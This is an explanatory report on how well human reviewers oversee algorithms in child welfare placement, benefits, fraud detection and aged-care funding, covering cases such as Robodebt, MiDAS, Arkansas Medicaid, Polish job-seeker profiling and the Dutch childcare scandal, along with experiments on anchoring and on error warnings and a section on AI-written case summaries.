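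The Wisconsin agency also had a tool that staff liked, 7ei, which tracks seven aspects of a case, such as relationships and the child's ability to regulate emotions. It doesn't recommend a setting or set a payment. A falling score prompts a consultation with a clinical supervisor, and teams meet to discuss the ratings. Staff credited 7ei with better outcomes for some families, but the agency invested heavily in training and meetings at the same time, which may explain much of the benefit. Workers also have less reason to falsify the ratings because no payment depends on them.

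### Matching a child with a family

Family-Match, the best-documented matching tool, is for adoption, where staff usually have weeks or months to choose a family. Two researchers who had worked at the dating site eHarmony designed it for Thea Ramirez, who runs the nonprofit Adoption-Share. Prospective parents fill in a profile and a compatibility assessment, a caseworker reviews both, and the algorithm shows caseworkers which families should suit a particular child.

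Ramirez said the score was "capable of predicting long-term success", according to FBC News' *Inspired by online dating, AI tool for adoption matchmaking* (2023). Dell's promotional article *Improving the adoption process with new connective technology* credits the tool with 847 matches and 375 completed adoptions in Florida after July 2018. These figures don't show how many of those children would have found a family without the tool.

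An Associated Press investigation (Taipei Times, 2023) found much weaker results elsewhere. Virginia and Georgia dropped Family-Match after trials that produced only one or two adoptions a year, and Tennessee abandoned its pilot before launch because of technical problems. Social workers in Florida, Georgia and Virginia said the tool wasn't useful and often led them to families who were unwilling to adopt the child. Florida agencies were more positive and said it gave them access to more prospective parents. Virginia and Georgia later resumed working with Adoption-Share, which let Georgia use the tool for free.

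So few adoptions is a poor result, but it doesn't prove that the compatibility scores were wrong. Many of these children were older or had serious disabilities, and a ranking can't help when no family is willing to take them.

The complaints about unwilling families are more informative about human review. A caseworker can discover with one phone call that a family is unwilling, but has no comparable way to check whether an adoption will last ten years or to notice a suitable family that the software ranked thirtieth. Staff therefore reported the errors they could see most easily.

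The Associated Press found that many agency officials were unaware that Family-Match's scores used more than 250 sensitive data points, including whether a child had been sexually abused or had a criminal record. A caseworker who doesn't know that the score already reflects a child's criminal record may count it against a match twice.

Every Child a Priority, software from Foster Care Technologies, is for foster placements rather than adoptions. It compares a child's needs with what foster parents can offer and ranks the available homes. Best Practice AI's *Identify the right match between foster child and foster family* repeats the claim that the software increases stability and the chance of permanent adoption. Even if that is true, it wouldn't show how well caseworkers review the rankings.

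### The 2025 executive order and the pilots that followed

On 13 November 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families* (2025), published in the Federal Register. It gave the Department of Health and Human Services 180 days, until 12 May 2026, to act on several goals, including expanding states' use of predictive analytics and AI to recruit and keep foster carers, match them with children, and direct federal funds. The department must also publish an annual scorecard that rates states on measures including matching and how often placements break down.

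The order does not require a person to review a match and creates no rights for children or parents. The advocacy group Children's Rights complained in *The Administration's new child welfare Executive Order raises critical question* that the order offered little detail on how the reforms would work or who would pay for them.

The Administration for Children and Families' *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) offered $6 million for about ten projects, with applications due by 13 July. The agency emphasised diverting low-risk families from the system and flagging high-risk cases, both of which concern removal more than matching. The Children's Bureau's *Technology-Enhanced Adoption Recruitment and Matching Innovation Hubs* (2026) describes another programme, in which regional centres will develop and evaluate technology for adoption matching.

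Indiana began a three-year, $600,000 project to match foster children with placements on 30 September 2026, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). The state plans to use data on past placements that worked to suggest matches to staff and foster parents. Harmony Gist, chief of staff at the state's child-welfare agency, said that people would review the matches and override unsuitable ones. She also described current placement decisions as unstructured and based on intuition. If she is right, staff will need a basis other than intuition for deciding that a match is unsuitable. The project is too new to have results.

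### One free home, a few hours and a judge

Indiana's caseworkers will often have few foster homes to choose from. Focal News reports that the number of foster homes there has fallen faster than the number of children in care, and that 228 children stayed in an agency office for longer than 23 hours in 2025. Everyone Saxena and Guha interviewed in Wisconsin said that most placements depended on which good homes were available. The UK also has a shortage. In October 2026 its government launched a recruitment campaign as part of a plan for 10,000 new foster places, according to the Department for Education's *National call to recruit more foster carers launched at Number 10* (2026).

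A reviewer can reject a poor match only if there is somewhere else for the child to go. Suppose the software gives Daniel a 40 percent chance of a stable placement in the only home with a free bed tonight. His caseworker may think the home is wrong for him but accept it because he would otherwise sleep on a cot in the office, and the log would record agreement. On another night she might want the top-ranked home, find it full and choose the fourth, and the log would record an override, so her view of the software can't be inferred from either entry.

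The Children's Bureau (2026) wants more than one foster home per child in every state by 2029. Even then, Daniel's caseworker would have a choice only if several of the available homes were near his school, suitable for a boy his age and willing to take him that night.

A caseworker may also have only a few hours to find a bed in an emergency, while staff in Wisconsin have up to 30 days to complete the CANS assessment. Daniel could therefore settle into an ordinary foster home before the algorithm recommends treatment foster care. Following the recommendation would then mean another move, which may do him more harm than staying in a home that provides the wrong level of care. His caseworker has a sensible reason to override the recommendation, or to lower a rating so that the algorithm recommends ordinary foster care instead.

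The judge comes in later still and may know less about the software than anyone else involved. Saxena and Guha explain that in Wisconsin the courts decide whether a child returns home, is adopted or gets a guardian, while agency staff only make recommendations. Staff might write in a court report that Daniel "needs treatment-level foster care" without mentioning that this level came from an algorithm and depended on a single anger rating, which his caseworker had raised from 1 to 2. Neither the judge nor the lawyer for Daniel's mother would have a reason to ask about any of this.

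Federal law requires courts to receive a formal assessment for some residential placements, but no federal statute requires an agency to tell a judge about every score behind a recommendation. There seem to be no published figures on how often judges learn about these scores, or on whether they decide differently when they do.

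## Evidence from benefit eligibility, care hours and fraud flags

Researchers know more about how staff handle recommendations in benefits than in foster placement, mainly because courts, ombudsmen and public inquiries have forced benefit agencies to explain their systems. Most of this evidence concerns serious failures, because systems that work rarely prompt an inquiry, so it can't be used to estimate how often review fails. In some of the best-documented cases, the agency removed staff from the process entirely. In others, staff could not change the result, could change it but seldom did, or received a flag without the reasons for it.

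### Decisions that nobody made

Michigan's unemployment agency began using its MiDAS software in October 2013. For almost two years, the software could accuse a claimant of fraud, set the penalty and start collecting the money before any employee looked at the case.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped checking after finding work. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could receive a fraud finding. The penalty was usually four times the alleged overpayment, on top of repayment, so a worker accused of receiving $2,000 too much owed $10,000 before interest. The state took the money from wages and tax refunds.

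Brown, Richardson and colleagues report in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* that MiDAS produced about 48,000 accusations, five times as many as the previous system. The 93 percent error rate mentioned earlier comes from a state recheck of about 22,000 findings that no employee had touched. Employees had played some part in the findings with the 44 percent error rate, but they probably worked from the same flags and unanswered questionnaires. A person who sees only an unanswered questionnaire has no more evidence than the software had. Michigan ended fully automated findings in 2015 and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

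Australia made a similar mistake with Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. Software compared the income people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the software spread the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights and treated any apparent overpayment as a debt. MiDAS had averaged a quarter's pay in much the same way. Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated such mismatches and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the government left that work to the people it was accusing, who sometimes had to find payslips from years before.

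The scheme wrongly claimed about A$1.8 billion from more than 400,000 people. Independent tribunals corrected only 0.05 percent of the debts, according to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023). Some tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal might have produced a public precedent, but the department did not appeal these rulings. It kept using averaging for everyone else until 2019, when it faced a challenge in the Federal Court. A Royal Commission later called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

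The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes a smaller failure after Robodebt. Australian job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other required tasks can lose their payments, and a third penalty cancels the payment altogether. They must then wait four weeks and reapply. Until 2022, the law required a penalty if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then made the penalty discretionary, so staff had to consider the person's circumstances before cancelling. Nobody updated the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. It cancelled the payments of 964 people before the department paused this type of cancellation in July 2024, and another 45 people lost theirs afterwards under a related provision.

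Public servants in this system still investigated whether each job seeker had a reasonable excuse, but nobody made the further decision that the new law required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that quality checks at both responsible agencies had missed the problem. Quality checks usually compare a case with the procedure, so they will probably pass a case that followed the procedure, even if the procedure omits a required step.

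### Nurses and assessors who cannot change the result

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help disabled people eat, dress and move about at home. Nurses used to assess each person and decide how many hours of care they needed. From 2016, nurses no longer made that decision. They filled in a long questionnaire, and an algorithm used some of the answers to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

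A nurse's assessment had given Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, 56 hours of care a week. The algorithm gave him 32, although his condition had not changed. Brown and colleagues report that his family began to consider a nursing home because the programme would no longer cover the cost of the care his mother provided. Thousands of others lost hours. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who sued Arkansas, told Axios that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. For more than a year and a half, it also had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked. During the litigation, the software was found to handle cerebral palsy and diabetes incorrectly, which mostly lowered people's hours.

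A nurse could see that Ledgerwood needed as much help as before, but could only tell him what the computer had calculated. Idaho's budget tool, which a court later struck down, did allow exceptions. Programme managers could raise a budget if the person needed it for "health and safety", but Brown and colleagues note that the state never defined the phrase, and appeals were long and difficult. When an exception is undefined, a manager can grant it, but a disabled person has no standard they can prove they meet.

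Australia's Support at Home programme for older people now has a similar arrangement. An assessor visits the person and completes the Integrated Assessment Tool. A rule-based algorithm then assigns the person to one of eight funding levels, and another sets their priority in the queue. An official called an assessment delegate issues the approval, so formally a human makes every decision.

As of early December 2026, assessors still cannot override the level of ongoing home support. Guidance from May 2025 let them accept or adjust the tool's results, according to the aged care news site HelloCare (2025), but they lost that power on 1 November 2025. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided before its 2024–25 budget to remove that power.

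Internal emails and briefings in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show that assessors could still depart from the algorithm to recommend a move into residential care or some short-term programmes, such as restorative or end-of-life care. They were not to use the override function to move someone between levels, for example from level 3 to level 4. In its talking points, the department praised assessors' clinical judgement but confined it to filling in the tool.

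The tool's early testing did not support this change. In 2023 the department collected 22,002 assessments and hired the analytics firm Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry assumed that a person might still make the final funding decision, and did not assess whether the system was good enough to replace that person. It also noted that assessors had used some parts of the tool, including the scale for depression in older people, with fewer than 3 percent of participants, or at most 660 people. This was probably because few met the criteria for the test.

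The department now cites those assessments, and more than 200,000 later ones, to defend the algorithm. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied in a report on 26 October 2026 that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the system's results. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically right or how often they were wrong.

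Requests for review are the closest thing to an error count, but they are a poor substitute because people who ask for a review, like people who appeal, are not a random sample. By March 2026, 989 people had asked for a review, compared with 178 in the whole previous financial year under the old system. SBS News reports that of the 606 cases reviewers had finished, 132 (22 percent) needed reassessing.

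The government has so far offered narrower remedies. Since 29 June 2026, assessors have been able to reopen an assessment and correct a clear mistake in the answers. Sector experts call this a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Because assessors can change the answers but not the level, it also tempts them to edit answers to get the level they want, like the Wisconsin caseworkers who edited children's ratings.

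The department argues that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it fairly. This is a serious argument, because two assessors can judge the same person differently, and generous assessors would use up money that other people are waiting for. It justifies checking overrides closely, and perhaps capping them, but it is a weak reason to keep a level that everyone involved can see is wrong. Australia's disability insurance agency shelved a comparable plan in July 2021, after critics of its 400 template budgets called it "robo-planning".

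Senators voted in July 2026 to restore the override, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool*, but the change has not become law. A parliamentary committee recommended the change again in November, as Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of 2027.

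### Polish clerks who rarely disagreed

Clerks in Polish job centres could override their software's decisions, as Australia's assessors want to do, but they rarely did. From 2014, the clerks asked each unemployed person a set of standard questions and entered the answers into software that scored how far the person was from finding work and how ready they were to look for it. The software then assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, were supposed to get special programmes, but many offices had little to offer them.

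The clerk could change the profile before it became final. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, clerks did so in 0.58 percent of cases. The reasons they gave for rarely changing it included lack of time, fear of how their superiors would react, and a belief that the computer was objective. Politicians and officials encourage that belief. GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights, observes that people very often portray the systems in Polish welfare as objective and apolitical, although they are not very sophisticated.

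An agreement rate alone does not prove automation bias, and this one misses clerks who adjusted the answers instead of overriding the profile. But a crude questionnaire is unlikely to have suited 994 of every 1,000 people, and the clerks' explanations for agreeing have little to do with the quality of the profiles.

*How context matters* (2025), an article in the *Journal of European Social Policy*, uses the Polish system to study whether frontline welfare staff can oversee such tools. Earlier research had concentrated on the mental shortcuts that lead people to rely too much on a machine. The article combines several research methods and identifies four other kinds of influence: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. *Human in the loop*, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' summary of a talk on the study by Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska, describes evidence that staff relied too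 much on the algorithm and that these influences limited their ability to oversee it.

In the Polish system, several things probably discouraged clerks from disagreeing with a profile. Policy tied every profile to a fixed set of services, and job centres gave clerks too little time. A clerk who saw the interview as data entry would not think it was their job to disagree, and the software did not clearly explain how it had weighed the answers. Training clerks to resist automation bias would have left most of this unchanged, because a clerk with ten minutes and a nervous manager has good reasons to accept a profile even when they know it may be wrong.

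Staff may also lose the knowledge they need to disagree with a recommendation. AUTO-WELF's *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, which draws on research in eight European countries including Poland, reports that many caseworkers become less skilled in their own field after automation and rarely take part in designing the systems. These are general findings from fieldwork, and the summary does not measure the loss of skill.

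Poland's ombudsman challenged the profiling system before the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that a statute, not a ministerial regulation, should have determined what data the state could collect for profiling. The government abolished the system in 2019. Other countries still profile job seekers. *The Automated Welfare State* contrasts Australia, where caseworkers have little scope to override the result, with Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, where they keep ultimate control. That difference matters, although Polish clerks also formally had control over the result.

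### A Dutch flag without reasons

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefit, used a statistical model to find applications that might be wrong. The model gave each application a risk score, and an official manually checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the official received no information about why a score was high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

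An official who knows the reason for a flag can check whether it is correct. If the screen shows that a parent has claimed for more hours than the nursery is open, the official can look up the opening hours. Without a reason, the official can only search the whole file for something wrong. Suppose 40 of every 100 parents have made a small paperwork mistake, such as a missing signature. Officials who search 100 flagged files will find about 40 with mistakes even if the flags are random, and the model will seem to be working.

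The tax authority often demanded the entire benefit back from parents who made small mistakes, such as failing to show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. This could mean repaying tens of thousands of euros. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority 2.75 million euros for its discriminatory use of nationality data.

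The model was only part of the scandal, though accounts of it sometimes give the impression that an algorithm did everything. In some of the worst cases, human investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped payments to all the parents who used it, without first checking each family. Human review of the model's recommendations would not have helped those parents, because humans had decided to treat them all as suspects.

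### What public claims of human control leave out

Agencies now routinely announce that a person makes the final decision. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch city, under a fictitious name, that publishes a register of its algorithms. One entry covers Avola, software that turns the written rules on welfare eligibility into a series of automated steps. Caseworkers use it to assess claims.

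The entry is more detailed than most public statements. It lists the data and legal articles that Avola uses, explains how to complain, and records that the city has assessed the effects on privacy and fundamental rights. It states that caseworkers have discretion over the final decision. The entry shows who is responsible and which law applies, but not whether caseworkers use their discretion. To show that, the city would have to publish how often caseworkers depart from Avola's result, in what kinds of cases, and how often they are right to do so.

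De Troya and colleagues asked eight people from the city's staff, civil society groups and municipal ombudsmen's offices to map how the whole system worked. The group identified hazards that it could not have found from the register alone, including wrongful denials, software that gets worse over time, and claimants who cannot contest a mistake. These are possible failures that nobody observed in the city.

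Missouri's Department of Social Services makes a stronger claim but gives less detail. An article in AI Magazine (2026) describes a "strict human-in-the-loop philosophy" in which AI serves as an administrative assistant and trained caseworkers are the "sole decision-makers" on eligibility. The article credits this arrangement with keeping the department within federal rules and guarding against bias while greatly reducing processing times.

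The first part may well be true, and for SNAP it is largely what the law already requires. But a caseworker who approved every recommendation unread would still be the sole decision-maker. The article does not report how many cases a caseworker handles, what they see before deciding, or how often they reject the AI's work. The claimed gain in speed could come from AI taking over the filing, which would leave caseworkers more time to think about each case, or from caseworkers spending less time reading the evidence. Missouri could find out which by measuring how long caseworkers spend on the evidence in each case.

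### Would better review have helped?

A reviewer can correct a mistake about one person, but if the rule or the data is wrong for everyone, the agency has to change the system, however good its reviewers are. Most of these cases involved both kinds of problem.

| Case | What was wrong beyond the single case | What a better reviewer could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's fraud findings | The system treated discrepancies as fraud | Phoned the claimant and the employer before accusing anyone |
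| Robodebt | Averaged income could not prove a debt | Obtained the real payslips |
| Australian job seekers | The software skipped a decision that the law required | Made that decision |
| Arkansas care hours | The software handled some conditions incorrectly | Restored hours that a person plainly needed |
| Australian aged care | Nobody yet knows how often the results are wrong | Changed a level that did not fit the person |
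| Polish profiling | Each profile limited the help a person could get | Moved a misclassified person to another profile |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Nationality raised risk scores, and small mistakes cost the whole benefit | Rejected flags that had no good reason behind them |

Human review would have helped most with the Australian job seekers, because the legal error in their case was the lack of human judgement. But nobody can say how many of the 964 people would have kept their payments, since a public servant might have considered their circumstances and still cancelled the payments.

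The case for Robodebt rested on promised savings that real review would have eliminated. If an officer had spent two hours on each of 400,000 people, the work would have taken 800,000 hours, or about 500 full-time officers for a year. If officers had only glanced at the averaged figure and approved it, the debt would still have been unlawful. *The Automated Welfare State* describes a better model in Sweden's student welfare programme, where case officers explained a discrepancy in income and gave the person an immediate chance to correct it.

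In Arkansas, nurses with the power to override the software could have protected Ledgerwood and others like him while the state looked for the fault. They might also have found it sooner, because a nurse who restored hours for five clients with cerebral palsy in one month would see a pattern that no single appeal would show. But they could not have repaired the software, and a client with a less confident nurse would still have lost hours. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) likewise argues that an override in aged care would not fix the scoring that made it necessary.

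The problems with Poland's system for profiling the unemployed began before any clerk saw a profile. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas counts the mismatch between the legal text and the computer system among the biggest problems. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, trace such discrepancies to decisions made behind the scenes during the system's development. Clerks could move a person to another profile, but they could not correct how the law had been translated into code.

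A Dutch official who could see the reasons for a score might have dropped a flag based on nationality. But if she had then found that the parent had underpaid the nursery bill by 200 euros, the rule as the tax authority applied it could still have led her to reclaim the whole year's benefit.

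## Designing and staffing the review

Even when a tool's rule is sound, review can fail because the agency set up the reviewer's job badly. Managers have to decide whether reviewers see the recommendation before they judge a case, what other information they see, how much work it takes to disagree, and how many reviewers to hire.

Two guides offer practical advice. The EDPS published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025 and followed it in May 2026 with a checklist for EU institutions, which the law firm DLA Piper considers useful well beyond them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote the other guide, *Rethinking the Loop*, for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. They acknowledge that research gives no concrete answers about which kinds of oversight work in benefits offices. Much of the evidence on design comes from experiments with students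 and other members of the public, so an agency should test a design on its own staff before relying on it.

### Judging a case before seeing the recommendation

In most public agencies, the software makes a recommendation first, and an official then confirms or changes it. This order may cause anchoring, where the first answer people see pulls their own judgement towards it.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested the opposite order. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three invented criminal cases from witness statements and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also rated each case, getting the first two right and the third wrong. One group judged each case alone, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's rating before giving their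 own judgement.

On the case the AI got wrong, 66 percent of the people who judged the case before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 37 percent of those who saw the rating first. Most of that advantage disappeared once the first group saw the rating too. When they had to confirm or change the rating, 43 percent of the first group gave the right answer, against 34 percent of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

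Only 25 of the 150 people ended up with the AI's wrong rating, and 58 gave the right one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium". They seem to have noticed the conflict and compromised. A benefits specialist might do the same by asking for more documents, which feels careful but can leave the claimant without money for another fortnight.

The second experiment used 260 people and nine cases with clearer evidence, and the AI was wrong about three of the cases. Judging first again led to better unaided judgements. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, for example, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for the others. But when confirming or changing the AI's rating, both groups did equally badly, and only about 30 percent of each got all three of the cases the AI was wrong about right.

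So an agency that asks for a first judgement also has to keep a record of it. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide first, using the AI as a second opinion, and having someone else settle disagreements. At Maya's hotline, the supervisor would record "investigate" or "close", with a reason, before the score appeared. The software would lock that entry, and a colleague would review any report where it conflicted with the score. The colleague is needed because the Douglas County teams, who also saw the score last, mostly found reasons to dismiss it. Neither experiment tested this final step, and hotline supervisors may behave differently from members of the public judging made-up crimes.

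Judging a case before seeing the AI's output takes more time, since the reviewer has to work through the file without help. The extra time is worthwhile for a prediction, such as a risk score or a recommended level of care, because no document in the file can confirm it. It makes less sense for a flag that identifies a specific discrepancy. With the flag, a specialist can compare Rosa's pay stub with the wage record in a few minutes, and hiding it would remove most of its value. The agency can show such a flag immediately, as long as the pay stub is next to it.

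### What belongs on the reviewer's screen

Reviewers need the original documents, and they usually also need information the software never had. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a summary of the EDPS paper, lists access to all the information needed to evaluate the system's decisions, in a clear and intuitive interface. The Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance goes further and requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

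The Dutch requirement is the more useful of the two because it gives reviewers the extra information that the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment lacked. For Rosa's claim, that might be a phone number and permission to call it. The agency should write document access into the vendor's contract, because connecting an old document store to a new review screen is likely to cost more after the purchase.

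Telling reviewers how often the tool is wrong is much cheaper, and some evidence suggests that it helps. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The rule was easy. In one version, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. An AI gave a recommendation with each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten of them. Beforehand, some students read that 20 percent of its recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 percent were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy.

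| What students read about the AI | Errors on samples where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|
| 20 percent of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80 percent of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% |

The first two messages contain the same information, so the wording may matter. But the only statistically significant difference was between the students who read "20 percent wrong" and those who read nothing, and only in the later half of these samples. By then, the students who had read nothing were following the AI more, while the warned students stayed cautious. The warning did not make students noticeably worse at the samples the AI got right.

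In a second experiment with 198 adults, a general reminder that AI can be biased and make mistakes cut errors on these samples from about 30 percent to 17 percent. In a third experiment, however, people who used the AI after reading the warning still made more errors than people who had no AI. The warning in the Joint Research Centre's study had little effect, perhaps because those professionals, unlike the people looking at coloured cells, had nothing to check the AI against.

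One overall error rate can also hide the pattern that a reviewer most needs to know. Vicente and Matute's AI was wrong about every sample with 40 percent dark cells and right about all the rest, but a student who read "20 percent wrong" could not have known this. If a benefits tool is wrong about 5 percent of all claims but 40 percent of claims with overtime, the specialist who opens Rosa's file should see the 40 percent figure. Some agencies show reviewers neither kind of figure. Officials in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Only 18 percent of the prisoners it rated high-risk reoffended, and Agudo and colleagues report that the officials don't see this figure when they use the tool.

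Giving reviewers useful reasons for a recommendation is harder. Regulators favour giving reasons, and the Dutch childcare officials who received flags without any had little basis for judging them, but experiments on explanations have had mixed results. Vicente and Matute report that explanations helped people in some studies and made them rely on the AI even more in others. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

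Part of the trouble is probably that "explanation" covers very different kinds of information. "Income instability contributed strongly to this score" gives the specialist a reason to believe the flag but nothing to look up. "The June wage record is $310 above the stated income; see pay stub, page 2" points her to the page that shows the overtime. An agency with money for only one kind should buy the second, although no experiment described here compares the two directly.

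### The price of disagreeing

If accepting a flag takes ten seconds and overriding it takes ten minutes, a specialist who overrides six flags in a day spends an hour on overrides. That gives her a reason to accept doubtful flags even if she doesn't trust the software.

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has built this imbalance into IPIC, a tool that recommends which immigration cases officials should pursue. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained internal documents about the tool, reported in 2024 that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one. In Catalonia, an official who changes RisCanvi's rating needs another person to approve the change, and officials disagree with the tool only 3.2 percent of the time. The approval requirement is not the only cause of this low rate, since officials also don't know how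 often the high-risk ratings prove wrong.

Checking an AI tool's answer can be laborious even when overriding it is easy. The Home Office has also piloted an AI tool, APS, that answers asylum caseworkers' questions about policy and conditions in other countries. According to the campaign group Open Rights Group, a caseworker in the pilot reported that the tool did not cite its sources, so checking its answers took extra work. Without a citation, caseworkers have to find the passage themselves or trust the answer, and those who are overstretched will be tempted to trust it.

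Agencies reasonably want reviewers to explain overrides, because the explanations show where the tool goes wrong. The simplest way to keep that benefit is to ask for one line of evidence for every decision, whether the reviewer accepts or overrides the recommendation. At half a minute each, 12,000 decisions a month would take 100 hours, which is less than one full-time reviewer. Staff will soon paste the same sentence every time, so the form should ask for a document and page number. An agency that can't spare 100 hours could ask for a reason on a random tenth of acceptances, which would take ten hours.

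Likewise, a supervisor who must approve overrides should also examine a random sample of acceptances with equal care.

### Authority, training and protection

An agency should write down what a reviewer may do without asking anyone. "Staff retain discretion" is too vague. The disabled people in Idaho faced this problem when a manager could make exceptions that nobody had defined. For a benefits specialist, the list might include approving the full claim, releasing a held payment, phoning the employer, and sending the case for a fresh assessment. The EDPS checklist also calls for oversight to be clearly defined, properly documented, and supported by training and technical safeguards.

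Limits are reasonable if they reflect the harm a mistake could do. An agency might let one specialist override a flag in the claimant's favour up to $500 a month, and require a second person for larger amounts or for any override that leaves the claimant with less than the software recommended. This would cost little, because most disputed SNAP flags involve smaller sums than that. (Rosa's entire disagreement with the software is about $310 of income.)

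Fox Rothschild's summary of the EDPS paper adds that reviewers should be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions". Polish job-centre clerks gave fear of their superiors as one reason for not changing the software's profiles. There is little evidence beyond such accounts, and studies testing whether protecting staff leads to more correct overrides are hard to find.

Some of the things that make reviewers afraid to override a recommendation are easy to remove. The most common is a production target. If the target is 40 files a day, a specialist who phones two employers will miss it and look slow to her manager. The agency can count hours instead of files, or count a file that needs a call as three. It can also keep individual override rates out of performance reviews and require managers to give written reasons when they reverse an override. Overrides still need scrutiny, because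 a supervisor who distrusts young single fathers can use the power to override as easily as a careful one can. Managers should judge each override on the evidence, not reviewers on how many they make.

Training is the usual remedy proposed for automation bias, and the least detailed. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban say that nobody yet knows what the training should look like or which skills reviewers need, and they advise agencies to monitor whatever training they choose. They also want training to continue after the first course so that reviewers keep questioning the tool, and they want agencies to hire dedicated staff for oversight instead of adding it to someone's existing work.

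The caseworkers in the SNAP chatbot trial couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one and never saw the right answers, so training could have reviewers work through old cases, some with wrong flags, and find out after each one whether they were right. Reviewers should also learn what the tool routinely does, such as averaging income over a quarter. Half a day of training each quarter would take a team of 18 a total of 72 hours, or about 1 percent of their working time.

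### When software writes the summary

AI summaries need separate rules because they determine which evidence the reviewer reads. A specialist can check an AI flag against the pay stub, but a caseworker who reads a two-page summary of a long file may not know that it left anything out.

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides who is barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. In October 2026 it published a transparency record, a form government bodies complete about their algorithms, for a tool that summarises the referrals it receives. Illingworth (2026) quotes the record at length in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. When a caseworker first opens a referral submitted through the online portal, the software attaches a summary that cites the source document for every point. About 16 caseworkers, who still make every decision, use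 the tool to triage roughly 1,200 cases a month.

The DBS tested the tool on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. It has not published how accurate the summaries were, but it lists over-reliance and omissions among the risks. Its protections include training, quality checks, a requirement that caseworkers review the source material, and automated checks that each statement follows from the passages the software retrieved.

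Illingworth points out that those automated checks can't detect a passage the software failed to retrieve. Suppose a referral about a teaching assistant runs to 58 pages, and page 41 records a complaint from another school. If the summary leaves out page 41, every sentence in it can be true and every citation will work, but the caseworker sees one minor incident and closes the case. Omissions are the most serious problem with summaries, and citations don't reveal them. Citations do help with false statements, because a caseworker who clicks on one will find that the document doesn't support the statement.

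The DBS still requires caseworkers to review the evidence, though, so Illingworth goes too far in treating a summary at the top of the file as a decision that the pages aren't worth a person's time. Caseworkers may well have time to read them. They average 75 cases each a month, so if triage is their main job and they have 130 hours for it, they have 104 minutes a case, far more than most benefit offices allow. But they may not keep reading 58 pages once they have read a summary and know what to expect.

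The agency could reverse the order here too, with the caseworker reading the main documents and noting the worst concern before she opens the summary to see whether it mentions something she missed. An omission from the summary then does much less harm, but most of the time saving is lost. A quicker option is for the software to list every document in the file and mark any it used nothing from, so that the caseworker can open those first. This wouldn't reveal a page left out of a document that the summary does cite, so it suits files with many short documents better than those with a few long ones.

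Social workers in the UK use AI transcription tools to record conversations and draft case notes. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* summarises a report in which a research institute warns of bias and invented statements. Almost all the social workers in the research said the tools brought real benefits. They also took full responsibility for the results, but differed widely on how reliable the tools were and how much checking the output needed. Councils focused their evaluations on efficiency rather than the effects on people who receive care.

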